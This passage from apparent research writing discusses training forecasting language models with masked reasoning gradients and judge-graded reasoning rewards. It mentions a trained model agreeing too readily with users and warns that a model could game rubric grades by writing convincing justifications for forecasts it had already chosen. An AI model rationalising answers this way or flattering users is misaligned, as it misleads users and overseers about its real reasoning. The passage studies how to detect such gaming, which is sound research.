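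The closest comparison so far comes from moral arguments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, using the model's own judgments of which answers were best argued. In the main version, a mask kept the gradient off the model's private thinking. On difficult dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed the original model's verdict 14.3% of the time and this trained version's verdict 6.6% of the time. The mask made little difference to consistency, but the version trained without it agreed too readily with users more often. The answers in this study were whole arguments, so the model could still learn to argue in text that the gradient reached, whereas a forecaster's answer is only a number.

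Another option is to train the reasoning and the stated probability with different rewards. Ma and colleagues do this in DCPO, using masks so that the calibration reward doesn't train the reasoning. When they removed the separation, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.128 to 0.258. Masking can evidently keep one reward from affecting the reasoning while another improves it. The same division is possible for open-ended forecasting questions, because the reasoning can be rewarded when the named answer is right. A yes-or-no question has no answer to score apart from the probability, so the reasoning would need a different source of reward.

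If the model searches for its own evidence, masking everything before the forecast from the gradient would also stop it from learning better queries. A narrower mask could cover the arguments but not the queries.

The judge's grades used to train DeepForecaster in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* could supply the missing reward for reasoning on yes-or-no questions. The judge's criteria include how well the reasoning links the evidence to the forecast and whether changes in probability reflect new evidence. Rewarding these could discourage forecasts that contradict the reasoning. But the grades are based only on what the model writes, so they don't show whether the cited evidence influenced the forecast. A model could earn high grades by writing a convincing justification for a number it had already chosen. One way to test for this is to remove the cited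 articles and check whether the forecast changes.
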